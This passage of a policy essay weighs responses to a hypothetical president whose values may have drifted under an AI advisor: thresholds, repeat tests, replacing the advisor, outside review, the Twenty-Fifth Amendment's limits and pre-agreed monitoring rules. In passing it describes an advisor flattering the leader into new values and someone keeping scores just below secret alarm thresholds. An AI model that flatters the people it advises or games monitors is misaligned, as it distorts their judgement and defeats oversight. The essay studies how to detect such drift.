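A 26 percent chance of AI-caused drift is too high to ignore and much too low to justify removing a president. The right response depends on what it costs if the suspicion is wrong. If *c* is the harm a response does when the advisor hasn't changed Lund, and *b* is the harm it prevents when the advisor has, the response is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

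c ÷ (b + c)

If having officials brief Lund on detention in place of the advisor does 1 unit of harm when unnecessary and prevents 9 units when needed, it is worth doing whenever the probability that it is needed is above 10 percent. If wrongly removing an elected president does 19 times as much harm as rightly removing one prevents, the threshold for removal is 95 percent. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula is still a reason to start with the responses that do the least harm if they turn out to be unnecessary.

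Repeating the measurement takes Lund a few hours. A second interview within weeks helps rule out a short-lived shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found. Another after six months would show whether the effect of the bombing is fading. A different interviewer should use new scenarios that test the same trade-offs, so that whatever distorted the first result is less likely to distort the later ones.

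Lund could then stop consulting the advisor on the subjects where she has changed, while still using it for farming or transport. Officials who don't use the same system would write her briefings on detention. This would stop the advisor from adding to any drift, but it wouldn't undo drift that had already happened. It would also slow her down and expose her to the officials' own slants.

If the evidence gets stronger, other people should review her major decisions on those subjects before she makes them. For example, two ministers and a retired judge might each read her original reasons for refusing a detention bill, then write an opinion on the bill. Lund would still make the decision. The reviewers should concentrate on decisions that are hard to undo, such as a military strike, more than on laws, which a later parliament can repeal.

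Staff sometimes limit a leader's role without any such arrangement. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026) cites reports that aides kept Donald Trump out of the live discussions during the April 2026 rescue of a downed American pilot in Iran, and updated him at intervals, because they thought his reactions would not help. After Woodrow Wilson's stroke in 1919, his wife, doctor and private secretary screened his visitors and reportedly made many policy decisions for him (Neale, *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, 2018). Nobody had elected these people to decide how much a president should do, however good their motives. A review that Lund has agreed to and can see is much less dangerous.

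Replacing the advisor is more disruptive, because her office has built its work around it. The new advisor should not receive the old one's stored memory, which contains a picture of Lund formed while she was drifting. Even without that memory, it will learn what she wants now, after the drift. If it flatters her, it would strengthen her new values, just as the old advisor might have strengthened her first impulses. The custodian should also make sure that the developer preserves the old version, because the auditor needs it to rerun the conversations.

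### Why incapacity procedures fit badly

The most drastic response is a formal finding that the leader can't do the job. The best-known procedure of this kind is Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which was ratified in 1967 and has never been used. The vice president and at least eight of the fifteen heads of executive departments declare in writing that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office", and the vice president takes over at once. The president can reply that no inability exists. If the vice president and department heads repeat their declaration within four days, Congress has 21 days to decide, and the president returns to power unless two-thirds of those voting in each house agree with the declaration.

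The people who wrote it had an incapacitated president in mind. Neale quotes Senator Birch Bayh, its main author, who said that inability meant an impairment of the president's faculties that left him unable to make or communicate decisions about his own competence. Representative Richard Poff gave two examples: a president who is unconscious or paralysed, and one too mentally impaired to make any rational decision, including the decision to stand aside. Lund reads her papers, answers hard questions and can explain why she signed the bill. Her sincere defence of her new values is strong evidence that she can do her job, even though it is only weak evidence that nothing improper caused those values.

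An alarm about a president's competence is also easier to check than one about values. In 1987 an aide told Howard Baker, Ronald Reagan's new chief of staff, that the president was "inattentive and inept" and that section 4 might apply. Baker watched Reagan at a meeting, found him alert and dismissed the report. Watching Lund for a day would also show that she was alert, but not whether her values had drifted.

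Section 4 could arguably be read more broadly. According to Just Security's summary of a guide by a Yale law clinic, inability need not be medical, and could result from, for example, kidnapping or a conflict of interest that prevents a president from acting for the country. If a foreign government secretly controlled Lund's advisor, someone could argue that she was in a similar position to a kidnapped president. But her staff could deal with that by disconnecting the advisor. The argument would be stronger if she saw proof of the tampering and insisted on keeping the advisor anyway, since that might suggest impaired judgment. Without something like this, a dispute over the weight she gives liberty is a policy dispute, which the clinic says section 4 can't cover.

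The procedure would also work badly in practice. Lund would contest the declaration within hours, and a little over a third of either house could restore her. To win the vote, her accusers would have to read her sealed interviews aloud in Congress. If they won, power would pass to a vice president who may share her new values or have used the same advisor. The section is also meant for temporary inability, so it doesn't fit a president who stands by her new values and has no condition to recover from.

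A panel of experts would not solve this. Representative Jamie Raskin has proposed a commission of medical experts and retired statespeople to take the place of the department heads. Its doctors could diagnose dementia, but they have no special knowledge of how much liberty a president should give up for order.

Many parliaments can remove a prime minister by a vote of no confidence, and a company's directors can usually dismiss its chief executive. Neither needs to find that anything is wrong with the leader's mind. If Lund held one of those posts, legislators or directors who disliked her new priorities could openly vote to remove her without proving where the priorities came from.

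### When the alarm does the harm

Politicians already use claims of incapacity against opponents. *Could the 25th Amendment be invoked against Trump?* (Jacobson and Sherman, 2026) reports that Republicans called for Joe Biden's removal under the amendment and Democrats for Trump's. In January 2026 Senator Ed Markey called for using it over a policy, Trump's push to take Greenland. By late April, more than 70 Democrats in Congress had called for Trump's removal on grounds of mental unfitness, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why invoking the 25th Amendment to oust Trump would never work* (2026). Such calls were still in the news on 27 November (Neal, 2026, *Trump Triggers 25th Amendment Calls With Jaw-Dropping Tantrum*). Some of these worries may be well founded, but when each party makes the accusation against the other's president, voters have little reason to treat it as a finding.

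A claim of AI capture would be even easier to make, because it needs no symptoms. When South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published Gemini's reply about Cabinet meetings, the opposition lawmaker Lee Jun-seok said that a president who governs by asking Gemini might as well be replaced by it. He added that Gemini had no criminal record and didn't swear (김 (2026), in *이준석 "통치 근거로 제미나이 드는 대통령, 대통령을 제미나이로 바꿔라"*). Yi reports that the argument spread to the president's suspended criminal trials. These attacks didn't require evidence that the president's values had changed. If Lund's rivals could point to an official alarm, they would blame the AI for every later change of mind, and she might keep a bad policy to prove them wrong.

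Lee's experience also gives other leaders a reason to be as secretive about AI as Trump, whom Han contrasts with Lee. Lund could go further and disband the monitors. While Wilson was ill, his secretary of state, Robert Lansing, called the Cabinet together 21 times to keep routine business going. When Wilson found out, he accused Lansing of trying to usurp his authority and got him to resign, even though Lansing had not declared him unfit. Lund might sincerely believe that the custodian and the auditor were trying to usurp her authority, especially if they reported after a bombing that she was too fond of order.

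The opposite danger is that drift raises no alarm. Suppose the rules call for action when any one measure exceeds 1.96 typical errors, and the baseline, the log and the confidants' predictions each stand at 1.6. None triggers an alarm, but if they are independent, their combined score is 1.6 × √3, or about 2.8, well past the threshold. Slow drift can keep each measure below the threshold for years while the combined score exceeds it. Sharma and colleagues warned in their classifier's instructions that value distortion may only become apparent over time.

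### Rules that limit the damage

Lund and the people who might use an alarm against her should agree on the rules before she starts using the advisor, because neither she nor the opposition will yet know whom the rules will embarrass. The rules would set out which results lead to which response, who must agree and what becomes public. Agreement may still be hard to get. *Dem's cognitive decline crackdown wins rare conservative praise* (Schmad, 2026) describes a proposal by Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez for cognitive testing in Congress. It won some praise from both parties, but her colleagues rejected it in a voice vote.

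To make disbanding the monitors harder, the rules could require the custodian to announce that monitoring has stopped, without giving any results. Voters could then ask Lund why. A 2017 House bill would have gone further by requiring a commission examining a president's fitness to take a refusal to be examined into account. For drift, counting a decision to stop against Lund goes too far, because she might have good reasons, such as a leak. The announcement would be of little use if she could also dismiss the custodian or the auditor, so their independence has to be settled in advance too.

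The rules should also require a full review every two years even if nothing has crossed a threshold. Reviewers would combine the actual scores and measure the total change from the original record. The custodian should keep the exact thresholds secret from the advisor and its developer, since anyone who knew them could try to keep Lund's scores just below them.

Human advisers should face the same standards. If the custodian would raise an alarm because an AI favoured order in 230 of 400 answers, he or she should also raise one about a national security adviser whose memos lean as far. This makes the rules fairer and harder to misuse politically, because a rival who demands that Lund give up her AI advisor has to explain why she should keep the human one. A log records everything the AI tells her, but most of what the human adviser tells her goes unrecorded, so the AI may look worse only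 because its record is complete. Comparing the AI's written answers with the adviser's written memos avoids this problem. The same standards may still lead to different findings, because a company can change an AI's instructions overnight without Lund noticing, and the same AI may be advising half her Cabinet.

Finally, each response should expire unless new evidence supports renewing it. Lund might receive her detention briefings from officials for 90 days, then go back to the advisor if a repeat interview found nothing. Mistaken alarms would then do limited harm, which should make the custodian more willing to report a moderate suspicion and Lund more willing to accept the report. Review by others is harder to make harmless, because waiting can cause irreversible harm. If the police believe a second bomb is hours away, Lund has to be able to act first and explain herself to the reviewers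 within a few days.
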